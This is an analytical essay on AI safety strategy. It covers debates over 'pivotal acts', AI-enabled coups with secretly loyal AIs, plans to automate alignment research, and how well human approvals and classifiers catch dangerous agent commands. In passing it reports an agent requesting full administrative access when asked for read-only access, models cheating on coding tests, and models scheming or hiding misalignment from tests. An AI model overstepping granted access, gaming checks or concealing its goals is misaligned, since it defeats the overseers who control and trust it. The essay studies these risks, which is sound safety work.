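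Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote the longest defence of pivotal acts in the same thread. He distinguishes a choice that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented whatever damage faulty tests might have done, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Bensinger fears that a rule against pivotal acts would have the same effect. He expects careful AGI projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra committees or partners, each of which would slow them further. Long plans with many participants can also fail in more ways, and their complexity makes the failures harder to foresee.

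Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes and mostly objected to Critch making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. His opponent in the thread put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same odds that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it. He proposed that both sides discuss both options in public. That seems sensible whichever of them is right, because a 2–5% chance is too high to ignore when everyone's life is at stake.

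### Whether the concept misleads

Some critics think the whole vocabulary of pivotal acts misdirects people. The commenter who gave the nuclear power plant example calls the concept a "wrong-way reduction" in a reply to Arnold's post about the definition, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. This is the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Here the messy problem is reducing the risk from AI, and the tidy one is inventing a story about nanobots that destroy GPUs, which the commenter thinks is harder. The commenter also challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

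The commenter would rather look for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, culture or a useful piece of mathematics. As AI becomes more powerful, companies may want some parts of alignment for commercial reasons, because aligned systems work better. The commenter doesn't claim that this is sufficient, but enough such forces could put the world on a safe path without any event that people recognised as important at the time.

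The same commenter thinks that one sharp division leads to others. People who divide actions into weak and pivotal go on to divide AI systems into those that can't perform a pivotal act and those that can, and then assume that tools for understanding the first kind will fail on the second. *Continuity Assumptions* has a table of such pairs. One pair is weak systems that won't kill you but won't help you solve alignment, and strong systems that would help but will kill you by default. If all these divisions are real, nothing people learn from today's AI will carry over to the dangerous kind. If capability is continuous, there may be systems in between that help a great deal and can't yet kill anyone, although the danger could still come before the help.

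Bensinger also defends the concept under Arnold's post. He thinks it makes the problem's difficulty easier to see, rather than adding to it, because people have to describe a sequence of events in the world. He thinks effective altruists have mostly avoided the discomfort of facing that difficulty by staying vague. He expects humanity to die unless it deliberately uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading. Under Critch's post, he compares a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock rather than to a desperate gamble.

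Arnold admits in the discussion that he is generally confused about how to think about pivotal acts. He suggests that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than water it down. His critic agrees that it is worth asking what safe state any plan is supposed to end in. Anyone proposing a pivotal process also has to answer that question, and "companies will gradually take safety more seriously" doesn't describe such a state.

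### Power to impose one policy

Christiano objects to how much power a pivotal act would concentrate in one place. A laboratory with a "decisive strategic advantage", strong enough to impose limits on computers everywhere, could impose anything else too, and only its own restraint would prevent it from doing so. Governments would therefore see the laboratory as a threat to their existence, and Christiano says they would be right. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is.

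A commenter on Critch's first post illustrates the difficulty with Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably took two states to build. It attacked a single known target, Iran's uranium centrifuges, and destroyed perhaps 10% of them. A laboratory would have to reach all of its rivals' hardware, including machines with no internet connection and spare chips in storage. A superintelligence would do better than Stuxnet's programmers, but the commenter argues that it would still need factories, suppliers and time, and that competitors and governments would notice.

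Later work on seizures of power makes the worry more specific. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, which published the report, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with such AI, even in established democracies. The report identifies three new dangers. Leaders could have a workforce of AIs loyal only to them, AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

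A laboratory that planned a pivotal act by force would need capabilities that nobody else had, and AIs that obeyed a handful of people without alerting anyone outside. An honest laboratory and a power-hungry one would look much the same from the outside until they acted, and perhaps for some time afterwards. Other people would therefore have good reason to fear the honest laboratory too, which supports both Critch and Christiano.

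Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their frontier systems with several other parties. They also want governments to increase oversight of these projects and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. These measures would hinder a well-meant pivotal act as much as a coup, so leaving one laboratory able to act alone means accepting weaker protection against coups.

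The same research also raises a problem for Critch's plan, because it lists heads of state and generals among the likely plotters. Taking shutdown tools away from AI companies and giving them to a government may therefore only change who can misuse them. The plan helps if several independent bodies have to agree before anyone uses the tools. Human oversight of the AI doesn't solve this problem either, because if the plotters are also the supervisors, an AI that does exactly what its supervisors want will help them carry out the plot. Plotters would also have to keep the group small, which leaves few people to check the AI and makes it easier for a misaligned one to take power for itself.

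Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the report can show that the danger is plausible but not how likely it is. Christiano's claim about how governments would respond has more historical support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computing that looks harmless.

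Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. If a laboratory were known to be planning a pivotal act, its work would no longer look harmless, and governments would lose one of their main reasons for restraint.

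### Trading technical ability for political ability

Most of the participants describe a choice between one powerful actor and many cooperating ones. A commenter on Critch's first post suggests a trade-off between technical and political ability, where having less of one means needing more of the other. At one extreme, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and at the other, a leader who already controlled the whole world would need no AI. Neither extreme is realistic, so a practical plan needs some of both. Critch liked the idea and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability mostly helps them act with others' consent.

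This changes the claim that a pivotal act needs more power than is safe. The needed power *N* is no longer one fixed number, because it falls as political cooperation *c* rises. If *U* is the greatest capability that people can use safely under supervision, a plan is feasible when

*N*(*c*) ≤ *U*.

Without cooperation, *N* is the capability needed to overpower every other developer, and Yudkowsky is probably right that nobody could safely supervise an AI that strong. At the other extreme, a worldwide agreement to close the large data centres would need no advanced AI.

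A supervised AI can do less than the same AI left alone, because people take time to check its work, forbid some actions outright, and have to avoid tasks they can't check. The commenter compares this to a phone app, which should have only the permissions it needs, and gives the example of removing computer code from a model's training data. Each restriction makes the AI safer but leaves more to be done through politics, above all gaining time. A developer that reviews everything its AI does will fall behind one that doesn't, unless an agreement or law slows the careless one too. Bensinger worries that careful projects will fall behind in this way.

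A supervised AI might help to produce some of that cooperation. Critch's demonstrations require only an AI that changes the minds of people who can make rules, not one that could defeat anyone. The commenter expects that a shock won't make political actors smarter but may change their priorities, so it helps to have plans ready. For example, rapid vaccine approval would have been much easier to get if, before COVID-19 arrived, someone had built vaccine factories, designed emergency trials and met the regulators.

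The two abilities aren't fully interchangeable, however. Governments can stop a training run by agreeing to, but aligning an AI requires someone to do the research. Christiano expects AI to help with that research well before any AI is powerful enough to overpower people.

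## Replacing one act with a large amount of AI safety research

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that looking for a single pivotal act leads people to unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should do. He thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without such an act by doing alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and taking the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow.

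Demonstrations help by persuading people to slow down. Using up openings works through ordinary competition, since a hostile AI has less to take if trustworthy AIs already run the factories and guard the networks. Alignment research could make the next powerful AI safe to build, which neither of the other approaches can do.

### Whether the help comes before the danger

Research can replace a pivotal act only if AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes able to kill everyone. Christiano thinks it will. Much of research consists of having ideas, noticing what is wrong with them and proposing changes. He expects AI to do each of these in a small way well before it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it can also greatly speed up alignment work. He doubts that "smart enough to improve itself" is an important threshold, because he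 expects AI to improve AI through the same sort of research that people do, and to get better at it gradually.

Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano replies that AI could easily become good at research before it becomes good at manipulation, because developers train their systems mainly for research, give them tools for it and have many copies work on it together. This seems plausible, although developers also train models on human approval, which gives the models some practice at being convincing.

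In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc observes that companies already use models heavily in AI research but haven't yet seen the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky predicted. If the jump comes, its timing will determine how much alignment work people can get out of models beforehand. A commenter is not surprised that it hasn't happened, because people still had to direct the models closely and the models couldn't judge their own work for long. On that view, the jump should come when people stop being the bottleneck, which is also when AI would start doing large amounts of alignment research.

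Christiano accepts that the AI helping with safety research will also speed up the research that makes AI dangerous, and he grants that this help "doesn't make the problem go away". But he points out that in stories of runaway self-improvement, AI usually speeds up only the dangerous research.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will help capability research more than safety research. Developers can train models against capability scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best public models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Safety is harder to measure because a model that recognises a test of its honesty can behave well until the test is over, whereas it can't fake a high score on a hard mathematics test. Researchers also disagree about what some alignment goals mean, so they have nothing as clear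 as a test score to aim for.

### Two feedback loops

In March 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* turned Christiano's suggestion into a general strategy. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, as he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.) He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe enough to improve their ability to build AI safely, to measure how dangerous it is and to hold back when necessary. These improvements let them use more capable AI safely, and that AI helps them improve further.

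The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI does most capability research while alignment research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, Carlsmith expects disaster unless the problem is easy or developers hold back a great deal. Restraint also limits the safety loop, because a complete stop leaves alignment researchers with only the AI they already have.

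Carlsmith calls the most useful range of AI capability the "sweet spot". AI in this range can radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The upper end of this range is close to *U*, defined earlier as the greatest capability that people can use safely under supervision. Better precautions raise the upper end, and AI can help build them.

His plan is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, get the AI to do its best work, and direct much of that work at safety. He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists. AI might become able to take over before it can help much, or capability might rise so fast that there is no useful time in between. People might also have a suitable AI and fail to get good work out of it. He calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing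 not to. He thinks AI can still do safety research there, but only if people have already made enough progress on shaping its motivations.

Some researchers think this puts things in the wrong order. Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, write that people need to achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. According to a statement from early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading people, and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith replies that this would require a long pause, which he thinks is hard to get, and that it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it. He also notes that AI could help develop uploading technology.

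A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out a gap that matters for the race described earlier. The essay draws one line for how capable AI is and another for how capable it can safely be, but every developer has its own pair of lines, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company could stay in its sweet spot for a year while a careless competitor went past its own. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this complication elsewhere and left it out for simplicity. That is reasonable for a diagram, but a plan needs a way to get the careful company's research to the careless one, and a reason for the careless one to use it.

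### Three conditions

Carlsmith's target in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". An aligned superintelligence would qualify, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build, and he thinks it is probably much easier. People who could eventually solve the whole problem by themselves could therefore build an alignment MVP first and finish sooner with its help.

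A large amount of AI safety research can replace a single pivotal act only if people can tell good research from bad. They must also either prevent scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, or get sound research out of an AI that schemes. And they need enough time, computing power, staff and data.

Research is easiest to judge when its goal is to improve a measurable score. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record at it, and Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this group. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong in a system nobody has built. No experiment can settle such questions in time, so researchers have to rely on thinking and argument, which in fields like philosophy often leave people disagreeing for centuries. He proposes automating the experimental work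 first and using huge amounts of it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

He is also somewhat reassured that companies face similar difficulties. Models that cheat on programming tests frustrate capability researchers too, and anyone who wants AI to design drugs or business strategies has to judge work that is hard to score. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, but they might solve it too late. A mistake in a business strategy also does much less harm than a mistake about whether a superintelligence is safe.

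*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that judges miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal the test to the model being examined. Eventually the AIs' arguments may become too difficult for any person to follow.

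The researchers must also combine their results into one estimate of whether the next AI is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues think they could get this wrong even if every result is correct. Suppose five testing methods each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If their failures are independent, all five will pass a dangerous AI one time in 100,000. If all five depend on the same assumption, which is false 10% of the time, they could all pass it one time in ten. Copies of one model share their training and therefore probably many blind spots, so a thousand studies by those copies may provide much less evidence than they appear to.

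In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because an overly optimistic estimate can lead a company to release an AI that ends the research. Christiano is more confident that research can be checked, noting that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to have one. He calls Yudkowsky's contrary view about AI's contributions to alignment "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Both can be right about different kinds of research. Checking a proof is easier than finding it, but judging whether a laboratory result will hold for a far more capable AI may be as hard as any part of the original study.

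### The race in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the research has to speed up. Suppose that, at today's pace, aligning a superintelligence would take 10 years and dangerous AI is 3 years away. Without AI help, alignment would come 7 years too late.

Now suppose that AI makes capability research 5 times faster. The 3 years shrink to 0.6, and alignment research has to go 10/0.6 = 16.7 times faster to finish in time. If people must still do 10% of the alignment work at human speed, that part alone takes a year. Even infinitely fast AI would therefore speed up the whole only 10-fold, so the plan fails. (Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.)

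If all capability research first stops for a year, 1.6 years are available, and a 6.25-fold speed-up is enough to complete ten years of safety research in that time. People need one year for their 10% of the work. That leaves the AI 0.6 years to do the other 90%, which would have taken people nine years, so it has to work 15 times faster than they would.

In general, let *A* be the years of alignment work at today's pace, *f* the fraction that people must do, and *m* the AI's speed at the rest. Let *D* be the years until dangerous AI at today's pace, *k* the speed-up of capability research, and *P* the length of the pause. Alignment finishes in time if

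*fA* + (1 − *f*)*A*/*m* ≤ *D*/*k* + *P*.

With the numbers above, the length of the pause makes an enormous difference to how good the AI has to be:

| Pause | Time available | Overall speed-up needed | Speed-up needed on the AI's 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 years | 16.7-fold | Impossible |
| 6 months | 1.1 years | 9.1-fold | 90-fold |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 6.25-fold | 15-fold |
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 3.8-fold | 5.6-fold |

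The model also provides a partial answer to the objection that AI speeds up both kinds of research equally. If everything goes 5 times faster and people are not a bottleneck, alignment takes 2 years and dangerous AI arrives in 0.6 years. Alignment is then solved 1.4 years after dangerous AI arrives, instead of 7, so a much shorter pause would close the gap. With the 10% human share, the necessary pause is 2.2 years. But at this speed, each month of pause means giving up five months of ordinary progress for a developer, so each month may be harder to get.

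Carlsmith notes that a year's pause before AI can help gives one year of alignment work at today's pace, while a year's pause with the 6.25-fold speed-up gives more than six. He doesn't conclude that everyone should race to the sweet spot before pausing, because early attempts at restraint may make later ones easier, and a promise to stop at the last moment raises doubts about whether the company will keep it.

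The plan's failure without a pause is fairly robust to changes in the assumptions. If people and AI work at the same time instead of taking turns, the human share still takes a year. Doubling the number of people might halve that, if they can divide the work, but the AI would then have to be 90 times faster at its share. Alignment is also a young field with few experts to hire. The fraction of the work that people must do matters most. It has to be below 6% for the plan to work without a pause, and at 5% the AI must be 95 times faster.

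Carlsmith thinks human review needn't slow the research down, because people could watch it as it proceeds and step in only when they see a problem. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AIs doing research would write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one part in ten thousand, so they would have to rely on summaries written by other AIs. Christiano originally said that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete well before its understanding of the world was superhuman, but he withdrew this after a commenter questioned it. He now expects people to still have a good deal to add.

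Most of what the model leaves out makes matters worse. It assumes fixed speeds, whereas AI's research ability grows exponentially in Lermen's simple growth model. It also assumes that the 15-fold AI already exists when the pause begins and is safe to use, that its research is correct, and that every developer stops and later adopts the results. On the other hand, the model treats nine-tenths of a solution as worthless. In practice, partial progress might be enough to align the next, slightly more capable AI, which could then do some of the remaining work.

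### One act or many inputs

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act excludes actions that only add to a large pool with many other inputs, and a single alignment paper by an AI looks like one of these. The AI labour in Carlsmith's plan is also for sale to everyone. When a company buys a million hours of it for alignment research, its competitors buy at least as much for capabilities research.

Arbital's example of a pivotal act is just a large amount of alignment research done by fifty uploaded researchers. If their work counts because it makes success much more likely, the work of a million AI researchers as good as the best human experts should count for the same reason. The definition doesn't limit how many researchers or separate results can contribute.

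The comparison depends on what the competitors are doing. The uploads think 10,000 times faster than their rivals, who work at ordinary speed. In the model above, alignment research needs to speed up only 3.3 times as much as capability research, but with a 10% human share and no pause, it can speed up at most twice as much. Faster research alone therefore doesn't give alignment researchers the unhurried time that makes the uploading example pivotal. Combined with a long enough pause, it could, and the combination would pass the card-deck test if it led the next developer to build something safe.

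Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", meaning that the necessary improvements can come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many people and AIs. Together these actions produce a pivotal outcome, though strictly speaking none of them is a pivotal act.

Eighty improvements of one percentage point each add up to eighty points only if they are different improvements, and results from copies of the same model may repeat one another or share a mistake. AI will also reduce the work needed to produce easy papers, probably before it helps with the conceptual problems that people find hardest to check. A company could then publish a hundred times as much safety research and still lack the results it needs to judge whether its next model is safe.

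## Human oversight in training and use, and the claim that it widens the safe options

Companies build their leading models in two stages. First they train a model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. Then they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts at tasks. For example, the model might try sixteen times to fix a bug in a program, and an automatic test might find that four of the fixes work. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those four attempts and less likely to do what it did in the other twelve. Developers repeat this on huge numbers of tasks, most of them short, and lc says they spend billions of dollars on these practice environments. The method works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research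 direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

After training, companies sell the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a move from short exchanges with a chatbot to delegating long tasks. That move is nearly complete inside OpenAI, where the company's agent, Codex, produced 99.8% of employees' AI output in a comparison with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

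OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the agents do little high-level planning and mostly work on bounded tasks, several at a time.

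Christiano predicted something close to this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and he also expected the large collaborative projects to become more automated over time. In such a project, people can catch a mistake at one step before starting the next, which they could not do in the single leap to nanotechnology that *AGI Ruin* assumed.

### Two reasons for a wider range

lc argues that this way of building and using AI "increases the scope of the 'safe' pivotal acts that we can perform", for two reasons. The process requires human oversight and involvement, at least initially. And the work that people entrust to models is much closer to their training tasks than Yudkowsky seems to have anticipated.

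Human involvement counts against premise 5 of the 2022 argument, that nobody could stop a misaligned AI capable of a pivotal act. The similarity between training and work counts against premise 6, that an AI can't practise for the act. If people can divide a project into steps like those the model has already done thousands of times, it has already had most of the practice it needs. But premise 6 still applies to any step unlike anything in training.

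The 2023 essay *Role Architectures* had already set out a similar plan. It argues that people can do ambitious work with AI that only usually does what they want, provided that each system has a bounded role and no single proposal or action carries high stakes. AI systems propose and evaluate plans, and people choose one and carry it out in small steps that they can revise. Even drafting a long-term plan can be a short task, so the AI that drafts it doesn't need long-term aims. A pivotal act as a whole has enormous stakes, so this approach works only if people can divide the act into steps that don't individually carry high stakes.

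lc's claim is also weaker than it may sound. Oversight can raise *U*, the greatest capability that people can use safely, and still leave it below *N*, the capability that a pivotal act needs. How far it raises *U* depends on what the overseers can catch.

### What overseers can catch

Choosing which tasks to give an AI avoids whole kinds of danger. People don't have to judge whether an organism is safe, for example, if they never ask a model to design it. But this choice doesn't control what an agent does during a harmless task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account.

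A person who approves each step can catch that kind of mistake before it does harm, which matters most when the action is irreversible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that asking for permission led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

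Anthropic tested how well these approvals catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that blocks commands it classifies as harmful stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

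Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about sixteen of the 116.

The study is limited because Anthropic sells the product, and because the testers weren't guarding their own code and so had less reason to be careful. But Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

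People do much better when they have something larger than a single command to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, thirteen times the rate for single commands. This fits a proposal in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that an AI should ask for approval only before consequential actions, such as making a large payment or firing someone, and that the person must understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits before approving. The AI might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them. People would probably catch more problems by making a few informed decisions than by approving hundreds of actions reflexively. However, they would be learning about each decision from the AI asking for approval, so they would need a second source if that AI were misaligned.

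Reviewing an agent's finished work catches errors that show in the product, but it comes too late to save a database the agent deleted while working. Reviewing also takes skill. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that in eight projects to modernise old research software, much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results, because the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right.

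lc is fairly optimistic about review, on the evidence of computer security. Current models are much better at it than lc is, yet lc thinks that as of April 2026 they did basically nothing that lc couldn't understand if they explained it along the way. They are better mainly because they read everything, test dozens of cases and don't get tired. A commenter replies that people might need months or years to understand a design for nanotechnology well enough to know that it would attack only GPUs. Both may be right, and together they suggest a preference for acts that consist of a great deal of ordinary work over acts that depend on one extraordinary design.

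Being able to stop an AI helps when other checks miss a problem, but only if somebody notices in time, so it does little against an action that takes a second. lc observes that today's agents accept new instructions mid-task without resisting. A commenter thinks it is too early to take much comfort in this, since more capable systems may pursue their goals more consistently.

Experienced users seem to rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. A study of Claude Code by Anthropic, summarised on jc-aiwiki, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. These users still watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise changes to code that they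 can restore afterwards, but someone has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

### The 27-hour time horizon

How long an agent can work without help also affects how closely people supervise it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something related. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed at some given rate, usually half. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs the agent several times on each, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the agent's chance of success is

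*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. If that continues, the best models will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

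The trend in models' time horizons is more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human completion times were systematically wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

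A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as 27 hours of unsupervised work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't describe a job that people can split up, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project.

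Agents do worse on real work, where much of this is missing. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September, he compares an extrapolated 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure that works out at about 12 minutes. Impossible requests may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

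This gap matters for lc's second reason. If real research closely resembled the practice tasks, agents should do about as well at both. They do much worse at real research, so the resemblance is only partial, and people have to supply what the agents lack. Judgement seems to be a large part of that. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

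For now, agents' weaknesses keep people involved. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed at least one human intervention. Helping a stuck agent is different from checking whether its work is safe, though the person may happen to notice something dangerous. As agents get stuck less often, people will have fewer chances to notice danger this way unless companies deliberately create other opportunities.

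The amount of work to supervise is also growing fast. In September, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that this figure measures running time, not productivity. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours for each eight-hour agent day. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use has recently been growing at that rate. If running time also doubled every month for four months, the reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each agent day.

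### Red cars and blue cars

Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* argues that the best and easiest-to-find methods for solving the problems we want an AI to solve also solve problems we would rather it didn't. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If he is right, people can't know what an AI is capable of from the work they train it to do. An AI that has practised only coding and research may also be good at taking power, and its supervisors would then be guarding against a weaker system than the one they have.

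lc thinks this "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. When a company spends more on training one skill, that skill improves much faster than the rest. If skills spread readily, lc asks, why don't companies simply train their models on mathematics, where problems are cheap to make, and wait for them to become good at law and programming?

One commenter answers that a model trained only on mathematics would soon stop improving even at mathematics, because it would learn the quirks of its practice problems. The commenter concludes that companies need variety to make progress on anything, and can push one skill only a little ahead of the others. Another commenter quotes an interview in which Amodei says Anthropic wants a broad enough collection of reinforcement learning tasks for the model to generalise, rather than trying to teach it every skill this way. Earlier models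 generalised after training on text from all over the internet. A third commenter leans towards lc's view, having been slightly surprised by how little reinforcement learning seemed to generalise in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The first commenter accepts that a model's training determines which skills are most advanced at any given time, and argues that nearly all skills improve from one generation to the next. METR found something like this when it looked beyond software, with similar exponential trends in other fields but different time horizons.

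Suppose an AI's time horizon on a dangerous skill is one-sixteenth as long as its horizon on a useful one, and both double every 3.6 months. The dangerous skill will reach the useful one's present level after four doublings, or a little over 14 months. METR doesn't measure skill at taking power, so the real lag could be much longer or shorter. But uneven skills give people a limited period in which to use the AI before the dangerous skill catches up. Point 8 looks wrong about how readily skills spread today, but it may still be right that AI eventually gains the dangerous ones too.

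The first commenter also objects that companies have trained their models to be best at software engineering and AI research, which are dangerous skills too because they speed up the building of stronger AI. lc replies that these skills are still different from being able to take over the world or manipulate anyone into anything, which models aren't practising. A model with only the research skills can't overpower its supervisors, but the race remains a problem because faster research shortens the time until somebody builds a model with the other skills.

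### Steady progress and sudden danger

Another commenter on lc's post accepts that capability has risen smoothly and denies that danger has to rise with it. If *c* is an AI's capability and *c*₀ the level at which it could escape control, the commenter's picture is roughly

danger = max(0, *c* − *c*₀).

Suppose capability starts 50 points below the threshold and rises one point a month. For fifty months there is no danger, and every model passes its safety tests. The next model is only slightly more capable, but it crosses the threshold, and the earlier models' good behaviour gives no warning of this.

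Christiano accepts part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, granting that AI systems might disempower people in an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance, and that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. But he doesn't think a safety method has to carry over directly from a weak AI to a vastly stronger one, because developers keep training as intelligence gradually increases. lc similarly argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as those that worked on GPT-5.2 nearly do.

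Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training weeds out any system that holds back, so people should see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can build nanotechnology. This argument is good for abilities but weaker for intentions, since a model could show everything it can do without revealing its goals. A commenter on lc's post worries that Anthropic's tests for misalignment rely substantially on models being unable to hide it, and that this evidence becomes less reliable as models improve.

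Small steps are therefore useful only if people can tell, before each one, that the threshold is still ahead. The users who stop approving each action after several hundred sessions are relying on a record that would look the same a month before the threshold as years before it. That record may be enough for the model they have been using, but its successor needs new tests.

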